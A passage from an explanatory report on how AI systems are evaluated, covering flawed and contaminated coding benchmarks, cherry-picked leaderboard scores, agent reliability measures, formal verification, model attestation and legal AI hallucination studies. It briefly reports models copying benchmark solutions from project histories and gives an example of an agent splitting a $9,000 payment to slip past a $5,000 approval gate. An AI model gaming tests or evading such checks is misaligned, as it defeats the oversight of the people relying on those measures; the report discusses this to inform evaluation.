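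SWE-bench Verified had a clearer purpose than most bias tests, and OpenAI had three experts check each problem before releasing the benchmark. But in February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on it and advised other developers to do the same.

One reason was faulty marking. OpenAI audited 138 problems that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and at least six software engineers reviewed each one. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of the problems. Some tests were too narrow. In one case, the tests required a function called `get_annotation`, which the problem description never mentioned, so a correct repair that used another name failed. Other tests were too broad. One description covered a single fault in a mathematical function, but the tests also checked repairs to two other faults.

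OpenAI chose problems that a strong model struggled with, so the flaw rate for the whole benchmark is probably lower than 59.4%. The audit still found about 82 flawed problems, or 16% of the benchmark. A model that failed all of these and solved everything else would score 84%. The best score had risen from 74.9% to 80.9% in the previous six months, which left little room for further progress. A benchmark is *saturated* when the best models are so close to the highest attainable score that it no longer separates them. Faulty tests can cause this to happen well below 100%.

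The other reason was *contamination*, which happens when test questions or answers get into a model's training data. This can happen without cheating, because SWE-bench problems come from public websites that developers also use for training. OpenAI became suspicious when GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that the company had judged almost impossible. In one, the hidden tests required a setting called `edit_only`, which the problem description didn't explicitly request. GPT-5.2's reasoning trace contained a note that a later version of the software had probably added this setting.

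OpenAI then used GPT-5 to question one model each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google about every problem. All three could reproduce some of the original repairs or details of the problem descriptions. Gemini 3 Flash did so for one problem when given only the problem's identification code. OpenAI published examples but didn't say how many problems each model had memorized, so it's unclear how far contamination raised the scores.

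Faulty marking lowers scores and contamination raises them, but the two errors don't necessarily cancel out. A model that has memorized the name `get_annotation` passes the faulty test, while a model that solves the problem independently may fail it. The benchmark can then rank the first model higher even if the second is the better programmer.

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, but it had similar problems. Hyrax's *SWE-Bench Pro Is Broken. So Is Your Procurement Logic* (2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew the recommendation on 8 July 2026 after finding that about 30% of the 731 public tasks were broken. A separate audit described in *SWE-bench Pro is even worse* judged 15–24% of the tasks unsolvable. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied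 solutions from the projects' records of past changes. Epoch AI guards against such copying in its own runs of SWE-bench Verified by deleting the later records and cutting off internet access.

### Would a programmer accept the result?

Code that passes every test may still be rejected because it is hard to read, ignores the project's conventions or breaks something the tests don't cover. In *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measured how often this happens. It recruited four maintainers, the people who decide which changes enter a software project, to review 296 AI-written changes without being told who or what had written them.

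The maintainers also reviewed 47 changes that people had written and the projects had accepted years earlier. They approved only 68% of these, so METR divided each model's approval rate by 68%. An approval rate of 34%, for example, became 50%. Even after this adjustment, about half of the AI-written changes that passed the tests were not good enough to accept, and the models' approval rates were about 24 percentage points below their test scores. Some rejected changes had poor style, but others did not solve the problem.

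The study shows that passing the tests can be very different from being useful to a project. We can't infer from it how often maintainers would reject a current model's work, because it covered only three of the benchmark's 12 projects and its newest model dates from September 2025. The models also had only one attempt, whereas a human programmer would usually get comments and try again.

FrontierCode, a benchmark from the company Cognition, tries to measure whether a maintainer would accept a change. Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Introducing FrontierCode*, describe how more than 20 open-source developers wrote the tasks and marking rules for projects that they maintain. The marking covers six things:

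- whether the change solves the problem;
- whether it breaks anything else;
- whether it passes the project's automatic checks;
- whether the model's own tests are meaningful;
- whether the change is confined to what the task needs;
- whether the code is well written.

The marking program checks the model's own tests by running them on the original faulty code, where they should fail. Some rules are *blocking*, meaning a maintainer would refuse any change that broke them. A solution that breaks a blocking rule scores zero, and any other solution earns a weighted share of the marks.

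One FrontierCode task requires a new function for printing warnings. Claude Opus 4.8 consistently used the function for the first line of a long warning and printed the remaining lines directly. This works today, but if somebody later changes where the function sends its warnings, a single message could be split between two places. The solution scores zero on FrontierCode, though it would pass under SWE-bench's method if the printed text was right.

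Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) has larger tasks, 43% more blocking rules and more emphasis on thoroughness. For example, if a prompt describes a fault in one part of the code, the model should also repair the same fault in a related part. The best model at launch, Claude Opus 5.5, scored 45.5%, compared with 54.6% on version 1.1. SWE-2 fell from third to sixth among the eight models that Cognition compared. In November, Anthropic reported a score of 49.1% for Claude Fable 5.2.

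These scores come closer to what the payroll company needs to know, but they are harder to check. Cognition keeps the tasks private so that they don't end up in training data, but this also prevents outsiders from searching them for faults like those in SWE-bench Verified. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* labels the earlier version "Not enough info". Cognition also sells a coding agent, Devin, so it has a commercial interest in how people measure such products. Another language model marks part of the work, and Desai and colleagues' results suggest that this can affect which models do well.

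### Publishing the best of ten scores

A sound benchmark can still give a misleading result if a company measures several versions of its model and publishes only the highest score. Chatbot Arena, also known as LMArena, ranks chatbots by asking visitors to pose a question and choose the answer they prefer from two unnamed models. These votes measure preference, which is an unreliable guide to accuracy. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) found that the site also let a small group of companies test several versions privately and publish only the score of the version they chose. Meta, Google and Amazon were among the main beneficiaries.

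Suppose a company tests ten equally good versions of a model, each with a true rating of 1,300, and publishes the highest measured rating. The measurements have a standard error of 10 points, so luck might put one version at 1,290 and another at 1,310. The highest of ten such measurements is on average 1.54 standard errors above the true value, so the company can expect to publish a rating of about 1,315. The expected excess would be about 6 points with two versions and 22 with fifty.

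A rival that tests one equally good version will score 1,300 on average. On the Arena's scale, a 15-point lead corresponds to winning about 52% of votes between the two models, a small advantage that can still change the order of closely matched models. The company could remove the bias by collecting new votes on its chosen version and publishing only the new result.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* reports a much larger effect in a simulation, where testing ten versions raised the highest score by about 100 points. For a gain that large, the versions' scores would have to vary far more than in the example above, either because the measurements were noisier or because some versions really were better. A company that picks a version that really is better isn't exaggerating that version's quality, but it has had more chances than its rivals to find a better version. The researchers also entered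 several private versions on the real site and found that a company could gain an advantage even with identical models.

In the best-known dispute, Meta advertised a high Arena rating for Llama 4 Maverick in April 2025, but the rating belonged to an experimental version tuned for conversation. The version Meta released ranked far lower. LMArena said that Meta should have made the difference clearer, and revised its rules. With clearer labels, buyers can see which version earned a score, but the labels don't correct for luck if the company picked the highest scorer of ten versions.

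### What benchmarks are good for

Benchmarks remain useful because they take few resources to run and let people compare many models on the same tasks. Desai and colleagues needed about 1,050 hours of processing time on high-end chips to study 53 models and 56 benchmarks. Developers can run the same test every week during training and notice when a change has made a model worse. Good benchmarks can take a lot of work to build. FrontierCode's first 150 tasks took more than 40 hours each, or at least 6,000 hours in total. But once a benchmark is built, its maintainers don't need to do any new work for another model to be tested.

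Capability benchmarks also indicate broad ability. Desai and colleagues found that tests of reasoning and knowledge ranked models in similar orders. This similarity is a weakness in a test meant to isolate reasoning, but it helps a buyer who wants to know which models are generally stronger. METR likewise recommends treating benchmarks as one piece of evidence about how useful a model will be.

The payroll company could reasonably use scores to choose three models from thirty. It would then need to test those three on its own software, perhaps by having them repair old faults and asking its programmers to review the repairs without knowing which model wrote them. A later section discusses the similar question hospitals face when a model passes a medical exam.

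The *International AI Safety Report* (2026) uses the term "evaluation gap" for the difference between how systems perform in tests before release and how useful or risky they are in practice. METR's figure of 24 percentage points is one estimate of this gap, but it covers only one benchmark and models that are now more than a year old, so the payroll company would have to measure the gap for its own system.

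## How can reliability be demonstrated, by testing or by proof?

Suppose the payroll company's own tests narrow its choice to two *agents*, AI systems that carry out tasks in several steps with tools such as a code editor or a database. Both succeed in 90% of trials. The first succeeds 90% of the time on every task, while the second always succeeds on half of the tasks and 80% of the time on the rest.

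Payroll work recurs every month, so the company cares about repeated success without a failure. If attempts are independent, the first agent's chance of doing a task correctly eight times in a row is 0.9⁸, or about 43%. The second agent always succeeds on half of the tasks and has a chance of 0.8⁸, or about 17%, of eight straight successes on each of the others, for an average of about 58%. The company could also give the second agent only the tasks it always gets right and leave the others to its programmers, whereas no task is safe to give the first agent.

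Buyers use *reliability* to mean consistent, robust and predictable performance across repeated runs and changed conditions, and an average success rate leaves out much of this. A developer can demonstrate reliability by running a system many times and counting the failures. For some properties of some programs, the developer can instead prove mathematically that a failure cannot happen.

### Measuring more than the average

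*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) proposes twelve measures under four headings, drawn from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. *Consistency* is whether an agent behaves the same way when it repeats a task under the same conditions. *Robustness* is whether it still performs well when conditions change. *Predictability* is whether it can identify when it is likely to fail, and *safety* is how much harm it does when something goes wrong. Each measure runs from 0 to 1, and higher is better.

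To measure outcome consistency, a tester runs each task several times and works out p, the share of runs that succeed:

outcome consistency = average over all tasks of (2p − 1)²

A task scores 1 if the agent always succeeds at it (p = 1) or always fails (p = 0), and 0 if the agent succeeds half the time. Steady failure is deliberately counted as consistent, because a company can plan around a task that an agent never manages. An agent that always succeeds on 90% of tasks and always fails on the other 10% therefore scores a perfect 1.

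The payroll company's two candidates have similar scores, 0.64 and 0.68, but their chances of eight straight successes are 15 percentage points apart, so the company should look at the results for each task as well as the summary. The score also depends on the number of runs. Rabanser and colleagues ran each task five times. Over five runs, an agent that succeeds at random half the time will score 0.2 on average, not 0, because luck makes some tasks look steadier than they are.

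Other consistency measures compare the steps an agent takes, their order and the resources it uses. An agent that always gives the same answer, but sometimes at fifty times the usual cost, is hard to budget for.

Robustness measures compare accuracy under normal and altered conditions. For prompt robustness, the tester rewords the instructions without changing their meaning:

prompt robustness = accuracy on reworded instructions ÷ accuracy on the original ones, up to a maximum of 1

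If accuracy falls from 80% to 72%, the score is 0.9. The ratio can miss some fragility, since an agent that fails the same number of tasks after the rewording still scores 1, even if they are different tasks. Two similar measures cover faults, such as a database that stops responding, and harmless changes in the agent's environment, such as a new date format.

For predictability, the tester asks the agent after each task how confident it is that it succeeded. An agent is *calibrated* if it succeeds about 80% of the time when it reports 80% confidence. The tester sorts the tasks into groups by stated confidence and compares each group's average confidence with its success rate:

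calibration error = sum over the groups of (group's share of tasks) × |success rate − average confidence|

Suppose an agent reports 90% confidence on 60 tasks and gets 75% of them right, and reports 60% confidence on another 40 and gets 60% right. The error is 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0, or 0.09. The published score is 1 minus the error, so this agent gets 0.91.

Calibration alone can be useless. An agent that is right 70% of the time and reports 70% confidence on everything has no calibration error, but nobody can tell from its reports which answers to check. The *Brier score* catches this because it works on single tasks. With c as the stated confidence and y as 1 for success and 0 for failure, it is:

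Brier score = average over all tasks of (c − y)²

A lower Brier score is better, so Rabanser and colleagues again subtract it from 1. The agent that always reports 70% has a Brier score of 0.21. A second agent is also right 70% of the time, but it reports 95% confidence when it is right and 30% when it is wrong. Its Brier score is about 0.03, although its calibration error is 0.125. The second agent is far more useful because its owner can send every low-confidence answer to a person.

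The overall reliability score is the average of consistency, robustness and predictability. For the separate safety score, a language model checks the record of each task for broken rules, such as refunding the wrong amount, and gives each violation a severity of 0.25, 0.5 or 1. Multiplying the share of tasks with a violation by the average severity of the violations, then subtracting the result from 1, gives the safety score. The overall score leaves out safety because serious violations are rare and averaging would hide them. If safety made up a quarter of the overall score, an agent that did something catastrophic in one task out of every hundred would lose only 0.0025 points.

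The safety score has a milder form of the same problem. A score of 0.99 can mean one violation of the highest severity per hundred tasks or four of the lowest, and a buyer needs to know how many severe violations there were.

### How reliable are current agents?

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two benchmarks. In τ-bench, the agent handles airline customers' requests, such as refunds and booking changes. GAIA has 165 tasks that are more open-ended and involve browsing the web, handling files and reasoning in several steps.

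| Measure | τ-bench (customer service) | GAIA (general assistance) |
|---|---|---|
| Overall reliability over 24 months of releases | Moderate gains | Barely any gain |
| Outcome consistency | Low, with no dependable improvement in newer models | The same |
| Coping with faults and changed formats | Near the maximum for most models | The same |
| Coping with reworded instructions | Varies widely; newest models modestly better | The same |
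| Calibration | Clearly better in recent models | Clearly better in recent models |
| Telling successes from failures by confidence | Generally improved | No clear improvement, and worse in some of the newest models |

Surprisingly, many agents coped well with a failing database but had trouble when a request was reworded. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because a larger model has more ways to attempt a task. Recent models broke fewer rules on τ-bench, where the most common violation was charging or refunding the wrong amount.

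These results cover only two kinds of work, and each benchmark used one set of tools and instructions. An earlier study had found errors in 24 of the original 50 τ-bench tasks, so the τ-bench results use the remaining 26, and each task accounts for almost four percentage points of a model's accuracy. Dropping the faulty tasks especially raised the predictability scores, because errors in the answer key had made agents that were confident and right look overconfident. The newest models in the study, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, have since had successors.

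A model that never fails is automatically consistent, so one might object that reliability needs no separate measurement. Rabanser and colleagues accept this for a perfect model but reply that current models are far from perfect. The objection still has some force for imperfect models, at least for outcome consistency, because high accuracy limits how low the score can fall. An agent with an average accuracy of 90% cannot score below 0.64, and one with 99% cannot score below 0.96. Some of the inconsistency in the study may therefore reflect tasks that were hard for the models.

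Easy questions are a better test of that possibility. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people can answer, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture are not steaming. The questions form 136 families of four, each with one original question and three variations in wording, objects or layout (Faisal, 2026, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*).

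The five best models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try. When Kelly and colleagues required a model to be right consistently, across repeated tries and the variations in a question family, the average fell to 85.8%. GPT-6.2 Astra scored highest, at 92.4%. All five models succeeded at least once in every family, so they had the ability but did not use it consistently.

Some of this fall is arithmetic. A model that is right 97% of the time, with independent errors, will get four answers in a row right 88.5% of the time. This compounding still matters in practice to anyone who needs a long run of correct answers. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and giving models more time to reason helped much less with visual perception than with text.

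The exam probably makes models look worse than they are on ordinary easy questions. Kelly and colleagues kept an original question only if at least one of five models got it wrong in four attempts, and they preferred failures that people would find absurd. The 85.8% therefore indicates how far models fall short of consistency on their known weak spots, not how often they fail at everyday tasks.

### How many clean trials are enough?

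Suppose the payroll company picks an agent and tests it 1,000 times without a failure. The company can then estimate an upper limit on the agent's failure rate, but it can't conclude that the agent never fails.

If the agent fails with probability p on each trial, the chance of n clean trials in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The larger p is, the more surprising a clean record becomes. By convention, statisticians rule out values of p that would make the record less than 5% likely, so the largest value they keep satisfies

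(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, and so

p ≈ 3/n

After 1,000 trials without a failure, the company can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is at most about 0.3%. At a million uses a day, that allows up to about 3,000 failures a day. The true number may be far lower, or zero, but the trials can't show that. To support a limit of one failure in a million, the company would need about three million trials without a failure. A single failure in the 1,000 trials would raise the limit to about 0.47%.

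This quickly becomes impractical in fields such as aviation. Aircraft designers aim for less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours, and supporting that figure by testing alone would take three billion hours without such a failure, or about 340,000 years of continuous flight. The same arithmetic applies to test mileage for automated cars, which a later section covers.

The formula assumes that the trials are independent. If the company runs 100 different tasks ten times each, and the agent nearly always does the same thing with the same task, the results amount to about 100 independent trials, not 1,000. The limit is then closer to 3% than to 0.3%.

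It also assumes that the trials are a random sample of the conditions the agent will face in use. Conventional reliability engineering starts from a known pattern of demand, but Rabanser and colleagues point out that agents don't have one, since they may encounter any website, tool or instruction. An attacker will also choose inputs that a random sample would rarely include. And a new version of the model is a different system, so the count of clean trials restarts at zero.

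Finally, a test record includes only the failures that someone notices. If the company's checks catch only half of all failures, a clean record of 1,000 trials supports an upper limit of 0.6% on the failure rate, twice what it would support if the checks caught every failure.

### What a proof covers

A proof covers every input at once, which no number of trials can do. For example, a program might hold a list of ten salaries and print the one a user asks for. If a user asks for number 15 and the program doesn't check the number, it will read whatever lies past the end of the list in the computer's memory. A tester could try a hundred numbers and miss the fault. A proof would show that the program reads the list only after checking that the number is between 1 and 10, so no request can make it read anything outside the list.

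*Formal verification* means writing such a proof in a language that a computer can check. A person or an AI system writes a *specification*, which states the property in exact terms, and then a proof that the program has it. A small program called a proof checker accepts the proof only if every step follows. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, argues that language models are ideal for writing these proofs, because if a model invents nonsense, the checker rejects it and the model has to try again. A buyer can therefore rely on the proof without trusting its author.

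Until recently, formal verification was far too expensive for most software. *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025) reports that verifying the 8,700 lines of code in seL4, a small *kernel* (the core of an operating system), took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof.

Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the company Theorem in which the model Claude wrote proofs about 123 open-source libraries, collections of code that other programs reuse. Google's OSS-Fuzz project already tested these libraries by *fuzzing*, which means running a program on huge numbers of generated inputs to see whether it crashes. The teams automatically turned the fuzzing tests into specifications, and Claude then proved that the test programs would pass on any input up to a set size.

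EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) describes proofs that 239 test programs exit normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check, on inputs under 64 megabytes. The number of possible inputs of that size has more than 150 million digits, so fuzzing could never try more than a tiny fraction of them. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) reports that the proofs total about 180 million lines. While writing them, Claude found and repaired hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, including one in libexpat, a widely used library for reading structured text.

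The property is weak. A compression library that discarded every file and returned nothing would never crash, so it could satisfy the same specification. The seL4 proof established more, because it showed that the kernel does what its specification requires. The number of libraries therefore shows how much less effort proof now takes, but it doesn't show that all 123 are correct.

Each proof also rests on assumptions about things outside the program. Claude's proofs are about code compiled for RISC-V, a family of processors, and they rely on a mathematical description of how such a processor and the Linux operating system behave. They don't cover programs that do several things at once, code that is loaded while the program runs, or faulty hardware. Most laptops and servers use other processors, but the restriction to RISC-V may not last. Eight days after Anthropic's announcement, Leip (2026)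 reported a proof for a complete program on x86, the more common type, in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*.

Assumptions like these can fail in practice. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (kirancodes.me) describes fuzzing a verified compression program and finding a memory error in Lean's *runtime*, the supporting software that the program needs to run. The proof had not covered the runtime. *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* (Keles, 2026) proposes dropping the phrase "formally verified software" and having developers list the properties they have proved and everything they have taken on trust. Such a list would be more useful to a buyer than the label.

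### Why nobody can prove that a system respects people

Once a computer has checked the proof, most of the remaining risk of error is in the specification. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026), written by two employees of a verification company, describes choosing the right specification and assumptions as the new bottleneck. Even an ordinary payroll rule is hard to state. "Never pay anyone twice" might become "at most one payment per employee per calendar month". Software proved to follow that rule would still block a separate bonus in December and allow a duplicate salary to be paid on 31 January and 1 February.

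Language models make similar mistakes when they translate rules for agents into formal language. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of 38 studies, found that the translations are usually well formed but often have the wrong meaning. A proof based on a mistranslated rule can therefore give false assurance, as can a benchmark with poor construct validity.

Respect for people is much harder to specify than a payment rule. Some of it can be stated exactly. For example, a hospital could require that its software never show a patient's record to anyone outside a list of authorised staff, and a programmer could prove that the software meets this requirement. But if a daughter asks an AI assistant why her father has been so tired, and the assistant has information that he is ill, telling her may betray him or help him, depending on what he has agreed to, what he would want and whether he is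 in danger. People disagree about such cases, and courts decide them one at a time. Anyone writing a formula would have to settle the disagreement in advance, and a proof would then show only that the assistant follows the formula.

Keles makes a related point about software in general by comparing it to a car. Engineers can say exactly what an engine should do, but no formula defines a good seat. Similarly, the closer a part of a program is to the user, the harder it is to define formally what makes it good. Developers can still prove some properties of such a part, such as privacy of records and limits on payments. These proofs are useful as long as nobody presents them as a proof of respect.

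### Proofs about neural networks

Ordinary programs contain explicit steps that a proof can follow. A neural network, the kind of program behind modern AI, is a long chain of multiplications and additions using numbers set during training. No line of it corresponds to a rule such as "check the number first". Researchers can still prove some things about its outputs.

The most common type of proof shows that small changes to an input don't change the classification. For example, a toy mole classifier might take two measurements from a photograph, a and b, and label the mole harmless if 3a − 2b is above zero. For one photograph, a is 0.5 and b is 0.15, and a different camera might shift a by up to 0.1 and b by up to 0.05. The lowest possible result is 3 × 0.4 − 2 × 0.2 = 0.8, which is above zero, so no shift within those limits can change the label.

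Real networks repeat this kind of step many times, with units in between that switch on or off. Each switch can double the number of cases, so 300 of them could produce 2³⁰⁰ cases. Verification tools avoid checking most of these by working with approximate ranges, but the ranges widen from layer to layer, so a tool may fail to prove something that is true. In 2017, Katz and colleagues proved several properties of experimental aircraft collision-avoidance networks, each with 300 such units. Later tools can handle some image networks with millions of adjustable numbers, though the proofs mostly cover small changes to particular images.

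Such a proof doesn't show that the verdict is right. If the mole program mistakes a melanoma on dark skin for a harmless mole, a proof might show only that it would make the same mistake on a slightly brighter photograph. Large language models are far bigger still, and the properties people care about in them, such as honesty, have no formal definition.

Developers can put verified software around a model that nobody can verify. The payroll company could install a gate between the agent and the bank that refuses any payment above $5,000 without a manager's approval, and prove that the gate works whatever the agent does. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* found that this general approach, checking actions as the agent takes them, is the most mature in the field and the only one with demonstrated use in real products. The approach's guarantees cover only one or a few steps at a time. An agent could get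 $9,000 past the gate by splitting it into two payments of $4,500, unless the rule also applied to the total.

The survey describes a study of customer-service agents in which blocking most unsafe actions did not reliably lead to safely completed tasks. For example, if an agent cancels a customer's old booking and is then blocked from making the new one, the customer is left without a flight.

### Is the tested model the one in use?

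Evidence from trials or proofs concerns a particular system. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) lists the match between the verified model and the implemented system as one factor in the quality of a formal proof. The system tested must likewise match the system in use, but Meta's Arena rating for Llama 4 Maverick came from a different version than the one released. A customer who uses a model over the internet cannot directly see which version is answering.

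*Cryptographic attestation* can close this gap. It works in four steps:

1. The tester computes a *hash* of the model's files, a short string of characters that works like a fingerprint. Changing a single number in the model changes the hash, and nobody can feasibly construct a different file with the same one. The tester publishes the hash with the test results.
2. The company runs the model on a chip with a protected area. The chip computes the hash of whatever it loads there.
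3. A customer sends the chip a random number. The chip returns the hash and the random number with a digital signature, made with a secret key that the manufacturer built into it. The random number shows that the reply is fresh and not a copy of an old one.
4. The customer checks the signature and compares the hash with the tester's. If they match, and the customer's connection ends inside the protected area, the answers come from the model that the tester examined.

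The customer no longer has to take the company's word for which model it runs, but must trust the chip's manufacturer and the chip's resistance to tampering. A *zero-knowledge proof* requires no special chip. It proves mathematically that an answer came from a model with a given hash, without revealing the model. For large models, generating the proof takes far more computing than producing the answer.

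Attestation covers only what goes into the hash. An agent's behaviour also depends on its standing instructions, its tools and the documents it can read, and a company could change any of these while the model's hash stayed the same. Including them in the hash makes the evidence stronger but shorter-lived, because every correction to the instructions changes the hash, and somebody then has to decide whether the old test results still apply.

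## How far can companies' claims about their AI be relied on?

Few buyers of AI products run a thousand trials or read a proof. Most learn about a product from the company that sells it, which knows far more about it than they do and profits if they think well of it. The company's statements can still be useful, but their value depends largely on who can check them and what the company loses if they are false. Both factors differ between four kinds of claim.

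| Claim | Who checks it | What a false claim costs the maker |
|---|---|---|
| Advertising, such as "98% accurate" | Usually nobody before the sale; later perhaps customers, journalists, researchers or a consumer protection agency | Often nothing; sometimes lost contracts, a fine or a ban on repeating the claim |
| System cards, in which developers report on a model's tests, limits and risks | Mainly the developer, though outsiders can repeat some tests | Embarrassment, and in some places a fine for misleading statements about serious risks |
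| Safety commitments, such as a promise to pause development | Staff, journalists and a few outside reviewers | Reputation, unless a law or contract makes the promise binding |
| Badges and rankings | The certifier or publisher, often using the company's own documents | Loss of the badge or rank, if anyone looks again |

### Why buyers discount true claims

The economist George Akerlof explained in *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970) how dishonest sellers can drive out honest ones. His example was used cars, where the seller knows whether a car is a "lemon" (a bad one) and the buyer doesn't.

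The same can happen with software that writes hospital notes. Suppose half the programs are good and worth $100,000 a year to a hospital, and half are poor and worth $40,000. Every vendor calls its program excellent. A hospital that can't tell them apart will pay at most the average, $70,000. If a good program costs $80,000 a year to supply, its maker loses money on every sale and leaves the market. Hospitals then realise that only poor programs remain, and offer $40,000. Any price between $80,000 and $100,000 would have suited both a hospital and the maker of a good program, but the maker had no way to prove its claim.

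*Closing the AI Trust Gap* (Papakonstantinou, Canca and colleagues, 2026) applies this argument to AI companies. A company that pays for safety teams and thorough testing can't charge more for its product if buyers see the same marketing language from every company. Investors have similar trouble. In a survey of 56 venture-capital practitioners that the paper cites, 73% thought companies with stronger responsible-AI practices were more likely to succeed financially, but only 14% rated their own ability to assess the risks as good. The survey is small, and such a gap would help the paper's case for independent certification.

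AI companies have plenty of customers, so the argument can't apply to every quality of their products. A hospital finds out within a week whether a program is fast and pleasant to use, but it may never learn how often the program leaves an allergy out of a summary or what happens to patients' data. Buyers are most likely to underpay for these hidden qualities, and vendors are most likely to neglect them.

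Michael Spence's *Job Market Signaling* (1973) describes a way out. A claim or action tells buyers something only if it costs an untrustworthy seller more than a trustworthy one. More exactly, if being believed is worth B to the seller, the signal separates good sellers from bad ones when

cost to a good seller < B < cost to a bad seller

Suppose a vendor of legal research software promises to pay customers $1,000 for every court case the software invents. If a good program invents 10 cases a year for each customer and a poor one invents 200, the promise costs the good program's vendor $10,000 a year per customer and the poor program's vendor $200,000. If being believed is worth $60,000 a year per customer, only the good program's vendor gains by making the promise. Printing "never invents cases" on a brochure costs both vendors the same, so customers can't use that claim to tell which program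 is better.

The law can make companies' claims about their AI informative by punishing false ones, but the penalty has to be large if detection is rare. A company that makes $2 million from a false claim and has a 5% chance of being caught will still profit on average unless the penalty is at least $40 million.

### Why silence can pay

In theory, companies should disclose their weaknesses even when no law requires it. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each showed in 1981 how buyers can infer poor quality from a seller's silence. Suppose four vendors' programs make errors in 1%, 5%, 10% and 20% of answers. If no vendor publishes its error rate, buyers assume the average, 9%. The vendors with 1% and 5% therefore benefit from publishing their rates. Buyers then know that the other two average 15%, so the vendor with 10% publishes too, and everyone can infer that the last vendor is the worst.

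Voluntary disclosure works only if the published figures are true, publishing them doesn't put a company at a disadvantage, and buyers notice which companies stay silent. All three conditions are doubtful for AI. Papakonstantinou and colleagues point out that a company that documents its system's limitations shows regulators, competitors and people who sue it where the system is weak. A documented risk that the company hasn't fixed can do it more damage than one it never acknowledged. A rival that publishes little avoids this risk, and buyers may even assume from its silence that its system has no problems.

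### Legal research tools

*AI washing* is the exaggeration of what an AI system can do. The term is modelled on "greenwashing", the exaggeration of environmental merit. *Responsible AI in Marketing* (Ozturkcan and Bozdağ, 2025) defines it to include negligent as well as deliberate exaggeration, so a company can be AI washing even if it believes its own advertisements. Typically, a company claims that a program learns for itself when it actually follows fixed rules. The cases below concern claims about how well a product works, which are easier to test.

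Judges were penalising lawyers who cited cases that ChatGPT had made up, so law firms had good reason to want software that never invents a court case. A *hallucination* is false information that a model presents as fact. LexisNexis advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations", and an executive of its main rival, Thomson Reuters, said its method "dramatically reduces hallucinations to nearly zero". Both companies used *retrieval-augmented generation*, in which a program searches a database for relevant documents and gives them to a language model along with the question.

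Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024), in *Hallucination-Free?*, put 202 legal questions to three of these products. They registered the questions publicly beforehand, so they couldn't choose ones the products were known to get wrong. An answer counted as hallucinated if it contained a false claim or cited a source that didn't support its claims. It counted as incomplete if the program refused to answer or gave no source.

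| Product | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Hallucinated, as a share of complete answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | about 21% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% | about 44% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% | 62% | about 17% | about 45% |

The last column, calculated from the others, leaves out questions the product didn't fully answer. Ask Practical Law AI searches a smaller collection of guidance articles and often gave no full answer. Its hallucination rate is similar to that of Lexis+ AI when all questions are counted, but worse than that of Lexis+ AI when only fully answered questions are counted.

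LexisNexis's slogan may still have been true in a narrow sense. When the researchers asked Lexis+ AI for notable opinions by the fictional Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, it linked to a real case decided by another judge. In another answer, it described a Missouri law against sleeping on state land and cited a real decision by the state's highest court striking down that law. The links worked, but a lawyer needs to know whether the linked case supports the argument. LexisNexis later said that its promise was "not perfection" and covered only the linked citations.

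Independent testing also depended on the companies' cooperation. Thomson Reuters refused the researchers access to the Westlaw product three times and granted it only after they had published their first results.

These percentages are now out of date. LLRX's *"Hallucinations" by West & Lexis AI?* notes that the study came before the companies' newer products, Protégé and CoCounsel. The researchers also chose the mix of questions, including 22 based on a false assumption, so the figures don't show how often a lawyer would have encountered an error in everyday work.

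In July 2025, Vals AI, a company that evaluates AI systems, tested three specialist legal products and ChatGPT on 200 questions from law firms. Vals AI's *VLAIR* (2025) reports accuracy scores of 78% to 81% for the legal products and 80% for ChatGPT. Lawyers working without generative AI scored 69% overall, compared with 74% to 78% for the four products. A product that errs in a fifth of its answers can therefore still be an improvement, which a buyer would miss by looking only at the error rate. The legal products averaged six points higher than ChatGPT on the quality of their cited sources, but the test gives little support to the idea that a private legal database makes answers more accurate.

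The market leaders are missing from these results, as Legal IT Insider's *Vals AI's benchmarking report for legal research is out* points out. Vals AI allows vendors to withdraw before publication, and Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Legal AI Research Eval* (2025) says that at least one major vendor took part and then kept its results private. The published scores therefore come only from companies that allowed publication. Vals AI also discloses that at least one participant is its customer.

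*How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?* (Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli, 2026) tested eight research systems, not commercial products. Between 8% and 48% of their answers contained at least one claim that the evidence didn't support, depending on the system and the body of law. These figures should be read with caution. The study's stricter measure counts only claims that the evidence contradicts, so it should never exceed the broader one, but it is twice as high (16.6% against 8.3%) for the best system's answers on civil law. The newest model in the study was GPT-5, which is more than a year old.

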